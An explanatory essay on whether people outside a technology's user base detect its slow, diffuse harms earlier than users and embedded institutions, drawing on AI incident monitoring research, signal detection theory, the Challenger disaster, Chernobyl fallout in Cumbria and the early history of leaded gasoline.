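# Are people outside a technology's user base better placed to detect its harms?

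## The question and who counts as an outsider

Some technologies harm people slowly. Lead from car exhaust, asbestos fibres and cigarette smoke each injured very large numbers of people over decades. For much of that time, the people who made, sold, regulated and used these products did not see the damage or did not accept that the products caused it. In many such cases, somebody had given a credible warning years or decades before anyone acted. Many people believe these warnings tend to come from outsiders, who could see the product more clearly because they did not use it or did not make a living from it.

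The claim under test is that people outside a technology's user base detect its slow harms earlier or more reliably than its users and the institutions built around it. The claim is about outsiders' position and doesn't require them to be cleverer or more public-spirited than anyone else. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), which draws policy lessons from case studies of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease, makes a more modest case for lay knowledge. Its editors value what workers, users and neighbours know because it complements what specialists know, but they don't assume that lay people are better informed. Their inclusion of users is in some tension with the claim, which favours outsiders over users.

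The answer matters because governments are now deciding who should watch AI systems after release. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main regulations and standards in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they typically give this job to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the systems. They also argue that these organisations may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection entirely dependent on reports from the people affected. If those people also miss slow harms, nobody in this arrangement will notice them, and regulators could mistake the lack of reports for a lack of harm. There is also no mature alternative. In 2026, after three workshops with practitioners, NIST, the US standards agency, called post-deployment monitoring "a crucial practice" but described the field as fragmented. But if users are the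 best detectors, a regulator who discounts their complaints in favour of detached critics loses the best evidence available.

### What makes a harm diffuse

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anybody did wrong. A diffuse harm is spread over many people and a long time, so no single case proves it. A diffuse harm can still be severe. Lung cancer kills, but an individual tumour is seldom proof that tobacco caused it, so researchers had to compare smokers with non-smokers to show that smoking causes the disease.

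When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, there is a victim, a time, a place and a vehicle, and a regulator can investigate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fatal collision as an example of an event very likely to reach the public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports. Its example of an event unlikely to reach them is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

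Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such harms "standing conditions", meaning that they are continuous and low in severity, affect a large population, and have no clear start or end. The group drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response and applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack. For psychological harm from chatbots, the group could not tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and the case qualified only once they pooled many conversations. Gomez and colleagues find the same weakness in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, since both tie their reporting duties to discrete events. Adding slow harms to the list of triggers would not help much, because a harm that is always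 present would trigger reports either constantly or never.

Far more incidents can happen than are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who seek support about them. They found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, one of the public collections. They then used usage figures and rates that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it applies one company's rates to every chatbot, and it counts bad replies rather than injuries. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would contain well under a thousandth of these conversations.

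### Four things that "outsider" can mean

The word "outsider" conflates four separate facts about a person: whether they use the technology, whether they are exposed to it, whether they depend on it for income or standing, and whether they can see the relevant data.

The simplest way to classify people is by how much they use the technology. A heavy user uses it much more than most, and a non-user does not use it at all.

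Exposure means that the technology acts on a person, whether or not that person chose it. Passive smokers, for example, breathe the smoke of other people's cigarettes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorts 962 entries in the AI Incident Database by who got hurt, and distinguishes users from two other exposed groups. These are "participants", who have to deal with AI in order to do something else, such as apply for a job, and members of the public, who encounter it in ordinary life and cannot opt out. Users can also be more exposed than makers. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a set of slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, describes how insulators and builders who worked with asbestos faced more danger than the factory workers who produced it, while researchers concentrated on the factories. Some people died after only washing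 a worker's overalls.

People exposed to a harm have first-hand evidence of it, so it matters who they are. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and found that most hurt people who had not interacted with the system, such as the subjects of faked pornography. This seems to favour non-users as detectors, but the count comes from databases that define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues warn that cumulative harms, such as psychological addiction, isolation or weaker critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in these databases and may fall largely on users. Users may therefore hold the first-hand evidence of slow harms.

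An embedded institution is an organisation whose income, authority or routines depend on the technology: its maker, a laboratory that the maker funds, or a regulator that answers to the industry. When BSE (mad cow disease) appeared in British cattle, the responsible ministry answered first to the industry and second to consumers, according to the European Environment Agency, and it took some 17 months to tell the Department of Health. An independent observer has no financial or career stake in the technology, whether or not they use it. A financial stake can also encourage people to detect harm. Some American and Canadian insurers, who stood to pay for illness caused by asbestos, had grown wary of covering it by 1918, decades before regulators did much about it.

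Detecting harms also depends on access to data, and someone who thinks clearly but has no records may miss them. The European Environment Agency concluded that regulators' appraisals often fail because they rely on information that a product's makers produce and own. The chatbot estimate above likewise relies on rates that only OpenAI could measure.

These four facts combine freely, as some typical positions show.

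| Person | Uses it? | Exposed? | Depends on it? | Sees the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoker | No | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor employed by an asbestos firm | No | A little | Yes | Yes, workers' health records |
| Academic who uses a chatbot every day | Yes | Yes | No | Own use and published figures |
| Employee who leaks a platform's internal research | Usually | Usually | Yes, at least until the leak | Yes |
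| Government factory inspector | No | On visits | No | In part |
| Insurer of an asbestos firm | No | No | Yes, but loses money if people fall ill | Claims records |

The company doctor doesn't use the product but has good reason to keep quiet, while the academic uses it daily and has no such reason. The doctor is therefore an outsider only if the word means a non-user, and the academic only if it means an independent observer. When a university team finds something that a company missed, this is evidence about independence, but it is evidence about non-use only if we also know whether the team used the product. The leaking employee causes a different confusion, because newspapers and outside critics may get the credit for something that a person inside the company discovered with the company's own data.

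Each case history below has a small table with the detectors' positions on these four dimensions.

### From noticing to being believed

Detecting a harm takes several steps. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described how people may come to recognise an injury (naming), then hold someone responsible for it (blaming), then press a claim (claiming), and how the process can stall at any point. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar process for AI incidents, with six filters between the harm and its entry in a database. For slow harms, four stages are enough: noticing that something is wrong, attributing it to the technology, publishing the finding, and being believed. First detection is the earliest documented moment at which someone noticed the harm and said so. Attribution, or showing that the technology caused the harm, comes later,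 often much later.

People who do well at one stage can do badly at the next. Workers who handled asbestos, or the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, were aware of patterns of illness before regulators recognised them. Yet some asbestos workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as a sign that the material was harmless. This reasoning, which the European Environment Agency calls the "pensioners' party fallacy", overlooks those who had died. Good data do not guarantee that a harm will be recognised either. A satellite programme dedicated to monitoring the ozone layer had picked up severe depletion before 1985, but the people who handled the results thought them suspect and set them aside. An experiment with another purpose revealed the Antarctic ozone hole.

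People who notice a harm may still fail to publish it. In 1988 a British expert committee on BSE thought that science might justify keeping all cattle brains out of human food, but it censored itself because it judged that politicians would not accept the measure. Other people have no way to publish what they notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, contains no child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

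Even a correct, published warning may change nothing. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that sharp asbestos particles in workroom air had harmful effects. According to the slides from CHE, a doctor assured a government inquiry eight years later that disease was less likely because firms now took considerable trouble to stop workers inhaling the dust. Significant restrictions came only in the 1960s and 1970s.

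The stages also help in interpreting evidence about companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before the incident or in their next filing, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent news media. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. These filings exist to inform investors, and a company need mention only what a reasonable investor would care about, so it may know of a harm and have no duty to disclose it. The study measured what companies disclosed, so we can't tell from it whether they noticed the harms they left out.

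A warning has to pass every stage, so the chances multiply. In an invented example, a worker has an 80% chance of noticing a harm, then a 20% chance of tracing it to the right cause, a 10% chance of publishing the finding and a 50% chance of being believed. The worker's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.8%. An academic has only a 10% chance of noticing the harm but 60%, 90% and 50% chances at the later stages, which gives 2.7%. The academic is therefore more than three times as likely to be credited with discovering the harm, despite being an eighth as likely to notice it.

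### The selection problem

People remember Lucy Deane because she was right. The European Environment Agency's editors asked each case study's author when the first credible scientific warning of the hazard came. Collections of hazards that proved real can show how long people took to respond to a true warning, but not how often similar warnings from similar people are wrong.

A list of vindicated warnings can't show how often outsiders are right, because it leaves out their false alarms. If outsiders warned about a thousand technologies and were right about twenty, their warnings were right 2% of the time, but if they warned about only twenty-five and were right about the same twenty, the rate was 80%. A historian who collects vindicated warnings would have the same twenty cases either way, and studying them more closely wouldn't reveal which rate was true. Being early also proves less than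 it seems to, because a person who objects to everything new (a low threshold for alarm) will be early on every true hazard without being any better at telling it from a harmless change (sensitivity). The slides from CHE cite a review that found only four false alarms among 88 cases, but any such count depends on how the cases were selected.

A list of discoverers also has to be compared with the share of people who don't use the product. If 60% of adults do not use it and 60% of the people who first detected its harms did not use it either, then not using it gave them no advantage. Some harms were never discovered. The lender in the credit-scoring example replaced its system before anyone identified the pattern, so that case can't be counted as evidence for either side.

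## Why a person's position could change what they detect

Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their threshold. It can therefore show whether someone who warned early had better judgement or was just quicker to worry.

### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, each suspected harm leaves an observer with an impression of some strength. Real harms leave stronger impressions on average, but because of chance and poor data, some harmless patterns look worse than some real harms. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from harmless patterns form one bell curve, and those from real harms form another of the same width, centred at a higher strength. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the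 observer is guessing, while at a d′ of 3 they overlap only a little.

The threshold is how strong an impression must be before the observer raises an alarm. An alarm about a real harm is a hit, silence about a real harm is a miss, and an alarm about a harmless pattern is a false alarm. Nobody can measure the impressions directly, but *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) gives the standard formula for calculating sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both rates and leaves d′ unchanged.

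In an invented example, an insider and an outsider review the same 200 suspected harms, of which 20 are real. The insider is more sensitive but also sets a higher threshold for reporting a harm. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if they swapped thresholds. Thresholds are measured in standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve.

| Observer | d′ | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision of alarms |
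|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.5 | 2.0 | 31% | 2.3% | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Outsider | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 14 | 56 | 20% |
| Insider with the outsider's threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 31% | 17 | 56 | 23% |
| Outsider with the insider's threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16% | 2.3% | 3 | 4 | 44% |

The insider is the better judge, and at either threshold would catch more real harms than the outsider for the same number of false alarms. The outsider catches more than twice as many of the 20 real harms only because they are willing to raise 56 false alarms. A historian who looked only at the real harms would see the outsider's lead but not the false alarms. If the evidence for each harm built up year by year, the historian would also find that the outsider had usually warned first.

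That willingness may still be sensible. A harmless pattern and a real harm are equally likely to produce an impression exactly at the outsider's threshold. Since only one suspicion in ten is real, the odds are still nine to one that nothing is wrong, and raising the alarm makes sense only if missing a real harm is at least nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. At the insider's threshold, the odds against a real harm are only about 1.4 to one, so the insider is acting as though a miss is 1.4 times as bad. A person's position affects how bad each error is for them. A false alarm costs a manufacturer money through recalls and lost sales, while a missed harm damages the health of the people exposed. Two people with the same evidence and equal skill could therefore reasonably disagree about when to speak.

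### Why independent errors matter

The insider and the outsider can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose their errors are independent, so the outsider is no more likely to miss a harm when the insider has missed it. Then both miss a given harm 0.69 × 0.31, or 21%, of the time, and at least one of them catches about 79% of real harms. Anyone who investigates every alarm from either of them must also investigate about 58 false ones. A regulator with less time could choose to act only when both raise the alarm. They would agree on about 4.3 real harms and 1.3 harmless patterns, so about 77% of their joint alarms would be true, compared with 60% of the insider's alarms.

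Errors are correlated when the same thing misleads both observers, such as a faulty dataset or a textbook that is wrong. The gains shrink quickly:

| Correlation between their errors | Real harms caught by at least one | Joint alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 79% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 63% |
| 1 (identical) | 69% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the outsider has already flagged everything the insider flags, so the insider adds no new discoveries, and the outsider's agreement is no reason to trust the insider's alarms more. Similarly, ten engineers who all rely on one test, or ten critics who have all read the same leaked memo, may be little more useful than one. Capture–recapture, a method of estimating how many problems two searches both missed, also depends on independent errors.

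An outsider with mediocre judgement can thus be worth listening to, as long as their mistakes differ from those of users. This claim is weaker than the claim that outsiders detect harms better, and it is easier to defend.

### What might blind an insider

The most familiar explanation for why insiders miss harms is financial interest. People whose income depends on a product would like it to be harmless, so they may slip into motivated reasoning without being dishonest. That means they demand more proof of unwelcome conclusions than of welcome ones.

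Funding also affects what an institution can find out. NASA's internal safety organisation got its money and authority from the agency whose work it checked. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA cut its safety staff while flying the space shuttle more often, and how the safety office could not run tests that might contradict the engineers' assessments. Braver safety officers would have had the same poor information. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created a new office, but safety staff at its centres still drew their money from the activities they oversaw.

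Habituation, the fading of a person's response to something that keeps happening, can occur without a financial motive. Psychologists have long known that people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them over time, and *Beyond detection rate* uses signal detection theory to analyse this decline. It may happen because people get worse at telling signals from noise, or only because they become more reluctant to report a signal.

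Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster is the best-known account of how this happens in an organisation. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. All seven people aboard died. NASA had known for years that the seals sometimes eroded, and Vaughan began by assuming that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that about halfway through a year of reading testimony she realised the assumption was "a tremendous mistake", because the managers had followed NASA's rules.

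Vaughan found that engineers gradually changed what they counted as normal. When a flight with little or no seal damage followed one with damaged seals, they believed they had fixed the problem. Other damage arose in such unusual circumstances that they thought it unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the decision had been right. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

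The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they sound. If the true chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The same reasoning continued after the accident. When falling foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference and doubted that it was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

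New staff are not a reliable safeguard. Vaughan notes that newcomers may object to a practice at first, then go along with it once they learn how colleagues justify it. If so, their advantage may be brief. The experiments on familiarity described below bear on this more directly.

The shuttle accidents are imperfect models for diffuse harms because they were sudden, although the warning signs accumulated slowly. They are also cases Vaughan studied because something had gone wrong. She later spent time in four air traffic control facilities as a contrast, because controllers "get things mostly right", as she explains in ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018). Controllers also handle dangerous systems every day, so familiarity alone can't be enough to make people overlook danger.

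Members of a profession may also share assumptions that nobody thinks to check. In the same interview, Vaughan partly attributes the Challenger decision to a culture that engineers had acquired in their training. Shared training is usually useful, but it makes people more likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Even scientists outside the company may not help if they learned the same idea of what is normal. Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson would later dispute how much lead in the human body was normal.

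### What insiders can see

The Challenger disaster is also a good example of insiders recognizing a danger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the firm that built the boosters, warned against the launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at lift-off. The engineers saw the risk but didn't have enough data to persuade anyone, and their own managers overruled them under pressure from NASA.

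Discover Magazine's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* describes an earlier explanation of the accident, based on groupthink, in which NASA discounted these engineers partly because they came from another firm. They were outsiders to NASA, but they knew the booster as well as anybody and their employer made its living from it. Nothing about their warning suggests that distance from the technology helped them see the danger.

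Real outsiders misread much of what they see. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she compared the presidential commission's questions with the managers' answers and found that the commission had misunderstood how NASA made its decision because it did not understand NASA's technical language. She told Davies that many practices that looked suspicious afterwards were normal in aerospace engineering, where no ground test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle in flight. She needed about nine years, and tutoring from two engineers who knew the seals, to learn to tell which practices were normal.

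This kind of knowledge raises sensitivity. Every shuttle flight produced anomalies on many parts, so an outsider who treated each one as a danger would have objected to every launch, and would eventually have been right. NASA's engineers could judge many of these anomalies correctly, and they stopped flights to repair problems they recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. They did badly with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and diffuse harms are more like these than like clear threats.

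Independence without such knowledge may achieve little. NASA also had an external safety panel, which was less dependent on the agency than the internal office was, but Vaughan found that it inspected too rarely to make much difference. Senior officials who reviewed each launch relied on the project engineers for their analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way information moved through NASA concealed how serious the seal problem was, even though nobody was hiding it. The reviewers therefore shared the engineers' errors, and their approval added little.

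### Standpoint theory and its limits

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the central idea of standpoint theory the inversion thesis, which holds that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than the privileged do, because of what they experience and how they come to understand it. The privileged may have no need to know these things, or may prefer not to. Standpoint theory grew out of Marxist and feminist thought, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Sandra Harding among the scholars who wanted scientific enquiry to start from women's experience.

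Harding attributed the advantage to relations of power. Wylie recounts that Harding objected in 1986 to theories that traced a distinctively female way of knowing to early childhood. Advocates of a pan-African world view had claimed very similar traits for both African men and women, so being female could hardly explain them. The groups' common feature was that others dominated them.

*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) develops the idea closest to this question, the "outsider within", from the experience of Black women who worked as servants in white American households. These women saw the private lives of families they could never belong to. Collins cites the sociologist Judith Rollins, who took such a job for six months as research. Rollins once sat in the kitchen writing field notes for ten minutes while her employers talked as though nobody were there. Collins also draws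 on Georg Simmel's essay on the stranger, who hears things people would not tell each other and may notice patterns that are harder for people immersed in them to see.

An outsider within can make comparisons that a complete insider can't, while having evidence that a complete outsider lacks. Wylie adds that such a person has little reason to defend the insiders' view of the world. But she insists that the advantage is not automatic, because people can occupy a social position without achieving a standpoint, her term for a critical awareness of how that position affects what they know. Marginalised people may also lack the education and information needed to explain what they see. A factory worker near the Mexican border may understand exactly how managers extract more work, but not have the information to explain why the firm moved there from West Virginia. Some marginalised people also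 sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them, which *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) gives as another reason to reject the idea that the advantage is automatic.

Wylie reports that archaeologists began to study neglected questions about gender once women made up more than a fifth of new archaeologists. Nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism. So a change in who did the research seems to have changed what archaeologists noticed, even where they had no political programme.

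Standpoint theory favours people who are exposed and have little power. Those people may well be users, and merely not using a technology gives no one this advantage. Collins's domestic workers, for example, were inside the house every day and depended on their employers for wages. The theory is most convincing about social relations. A worker's place in a hierarchy gives direct evidence of how managers behave, but not of whether a fibre will cause cancer thirty years later. Wylie also grants that emotional distance from a subject can sometimes help people learn crucial facts about it.

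The sociologist Robert Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, argued that neither insiders nor outsiders have a monopoly on knowledge. He described an Insider doctrine, in which members of a group claim special access to the truth about it and say that others cannot reach it, and an Outsider doctrine, in which detachment gives the special access. He judged both "unstable and inadequate" when they rest on a single group or status, because everybody occupies many positions at once. Someone who is a woman, a chemist, a shareholder and a neighbour of a factory can be an insider in some respects and an outsider in others. Merton thought knowledge came from exchange between insiders and outsiders.

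### A test on the Cumbrian fells

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern England, Wales and Scotland. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria's Lake District about the scientists who came to advise them. The farmers were outsiders to radiation science and had no caesium readings of their own, but they knew the land well. They did not use nuclear technology, but they were exposed to it, and many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, the nuclear site on the nearby coast.

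The government's scientists first expected no effects, then announced a three-week ban on moving and slaughtering sheep. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that lamb from the fells, the high open hills, contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000, and that lambs excrete half of their caesium every 12 days. At that rate the level would fall to about 450 in three weeks, so the ban was long enough if the lambs took in no more caesium. The scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium and the new grass would be clean, as happens on lowland clay. But caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the hills, so it returned to the grass and then to the lambs. Some farms remained under restrictions for 26 years.

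This was a shared assumption, though not all scientists held it. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that officials listened to people trained in physical science. If they remembered correctly, training in a different scientific discipline was enough to catch the error.

On four practical questions, the farmers' record against the official scientists was mixed:

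| Question | Official scientists | Farmers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would the problem last? | Three weeks | Some believed the scientists | Up to 26 years |
| Could a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, use fenced plots? | Yes | No, hill sheep lose condition when fenced in | The scientists abandoned the trial for this reason |
| Could lambs wait on cleaner valley grass? | Yes | No, they would strip it within days | There was not enough pasture |
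| Where did the caesium come from? | Chernobyl | Many privately blamed Sellafield | About half came from Chernobyl |

The farmers were clearly right about sheep and grass, their own specialism, and the scientists ignored them. But the farmers were no better than the scientists at predicting how long the contamination would last. One Welsh farmer, in an interview Nisbet quotes, recalled presuming it would all be over in weeks or months. Nor did the farmers detect the caesium, since nobody can see or smell it at these levels, and the ministry found it by testing meat.

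The farmers' suspicion of Sellafield is harder to judge, but it was partly right. The official scientists relied on the ratio between two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster. Fallout from Chernobyl contained about two parts of the slower-decaying form to one of the faster, compared with about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists were far too certain when they presented this evidence at public meetings as conclusive proof that the caesium came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that about half of it had come from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire on the Sellafield site.

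But the farmers relied mostly on history. They remembered the secrecy after the fire and saw that the contaminated zone lay close to the plant. One told Wynne that any contamination in the area was more likely to have come from Sellafield than from anywhere else. That was a reasonable belief given the site's record, but it is also consistent with a low threshold for blaming the plant. The farmers might have blamed it just as readily if all the caesium had come from Chernobyl. There was no better evidence, because nobody had measured the high fells before 1986. When farmers asked for earlier readings, the ministry sent figures for the coast.

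The farmers suspected the Sellafield plant despite their ties to it, but they kept their suspicions out of media interviews, partly out of loyalty to the relatives and neighbours who worked there. Suspecting the plant was also against their financial interest, since news of long-standing contamination could have ruined the market for their lambs. Their stake seems to have affected what they would say in public more than what they noticed.

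Wynne interviewed the farmers after the official predictions had failed, when doubting scientists was easy, so the interviews can't show how many had doubts beforehand. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of later research that followed Wynne's model, similarly objects that researchers interviewed residents after a local environmental problem had arisen and, unsurprisingly, found that they distrusted experts. It also notes that residents had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

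Over the following years, farmers helped officials measure their sheep and discussed the readings with them. The farmers came to trust scientists from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a local research centre, whom Nisbet describes as plain-speaking and open about what they did not know. These scientists lived in the area and understood hill farming, and could also measure caesium. The farmers continued to distrust the ministry in London.

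## Leaded gasoline: a harm with no unexposed group

Researchers usually show that a substance is harmful by comparing exposed people with unexposed people. They could hardly do this for leaded gasoline, because industry had spread lead so widely that everybody carried some in their body. America and Europe phased out leaded gasoline 50 to 70 years after a clear public warning in 1925, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies.

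The lead came from tetraethyl lead, a liquid added to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, the noise made when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors discovered this use in the early 1920s, and leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The next year General Motors and its partners formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, under a name that left out the word "lead".

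### The warnings of 1922 to 1925

The earliest documented warning came before drivers could buy leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, quote a memo of October 1922 in which William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, called tetraethyl lead "a serious menace to the public health". He noted that making the compound had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning, and he predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets.

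One official wanted experiments on leaded gasoline. Another objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, so the Public Health Service should rely on the industry's data. Waiting for ordinary use to show the risk is a poor plan for a slow poison, since most people will have absorbed it before the harm is noticed. When the Surgeon General asked about safety, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

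Meanwhile, the people who made the additive were falling ill. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it "the House of the Butterflies" because so many colleagues hallucinated insects, and the New York Times later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning there. DuPont suppressed news of the deaths, and a local editor said whatever his paper printed came from the workers. In October 1924, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five of 49 workers died within days and another 35 had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations.

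The first signal therefore came from workers, and Clark's warning drew on it too. But the concentrated liquid acted fast, and symptoms such as snatching at imaginary insects were obvious without a comparison group. The workers had strong evidence about the danger in the factory, but hardly any about how dilute exhaust would affect people in a city.

The industry responded with an animal study by the government's Bureau of Mines. General Motors paid for it, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation approve the findings before publication. The day after the fifth worker died, the bureau announced that the public was in no danger. Several public health scientists objected that the study had used too few animals for too short a time.

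On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together for a one-day conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought only long and careful study could show the fuel to be safe. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading experts on lead, said that a factory could control its conditions, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" A doctor who had treated 39 of the poisoned workers reported that some had lead in their stools but no symptoms that he could find. He suspected many other people might be poisoned without anyone knowing.

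Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist from the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the industry and said there was no evidence of danger to the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if the additive were dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. But that was too little time to reveal a poison that accumulates over years. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most of the public health experts still thought it unfair to ban the additive without definite proof.

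The two sides disagreed mainly about the threshold for acting. Henderson, at least, does not seem to have been a critic who objected to every new chemical. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he recalls working on the medical side of American poison-gas production during the First World War, and says that the workers made phosgene and mustard gas without being poisoned. He thought tetraethyl lead unusually treacherous, partly because it had no smell to drive people away. This is his own account, but it suggests that he could distinguish between hazards.

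The sensible threshold also depended on what else could stop the knocking. Needleman and Gee's chapter describes how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend of gasoline and 30% alcohol, and praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knocking, though he said that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were saying that tetraethyl lead was the only available material known to science for stopping the knocking. If alcohol was a workable substitute, a false alarm about lead would have harmed the public much less than the industry implied.

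### The study of 252 men

The Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales two weeks before the conference, which asked for an investigation by seven scientists, funded entirely with public money. The US Public Health Service published their study in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Investigators examined 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline and 36 who did not, along with 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it and 21 who handled only ordinary gasoline. The other 61 men worked with lead dust and were included to check that the tests could detect lead.

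After seven months, the committee found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline if suitable regulations controlled it. It had studied only adult men and no children, and the fuel had been on sale for less than three years. The comparison drivers were also exposed to exhaust from other people's leaded gasoline, because they worked in Dayton, Ohio, in the region where the fuel had first come into general use.

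The committee knew its evidence was thin. It warned that wider use and longer exposure might bring chronic disease that its study could not detect, and it urged Congress to fund further research. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought the study "half baked". They were candid about its limits because they did not depend on the industry's money, but they still lacked ten years of follow-up and a city without lead for comparison.

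The Public Health Service never carried out the further research. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that the work should continue at the industry's expense, and the industry funded it for about 40 years. He ran a laboratory in Cincinnati, started with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors, and also became Ethyl's medical director. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained lead. A British committee also declared the fuel safe in 1930, but Kehoe and the American Surgeon General had advised the committee, so its approval added little independent evidence.

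### How Kehoe concluded that lead was normal

Kehoe first encountered a contaminated comparison group in an experiment on guinea pigs. He told the 1925 conference that he had put leaded gasoline on the skin of some animals and left others untreated, then found practically the same amount of lead in both. The animals had shared a room with used cans of tetraethyl lead, and dust from the cans had reached them all. Kehoe said that this had completely spoiled the experiment. Henderson replied that it was a fair illustration of what would happen wherever people left lead lying about.

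Kehoe's studies of people had the same flaw. At the General Motors plant in Dayton, he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs there, whom he called unexposed. Both groups were excreting lead. He reasoned that lead was a natural part of the body and that its presence was no sign of poisoning, rather than concluding that the second group was contaminated too.

Edsall and Henderson objected that everybody in the plant could have breathed the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for people far from any industry, in a farming village outside Mexico City. This was a reasonable response, but the villagers were also excreting lead, and he found lead in their dishes. Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) points out that they cooked in and ate from lead-containing pottery, a well-known source of poisoning. Kehoe dismissed the dishes as the explanation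 and took the villagers as proof that lead was normal everywhere.

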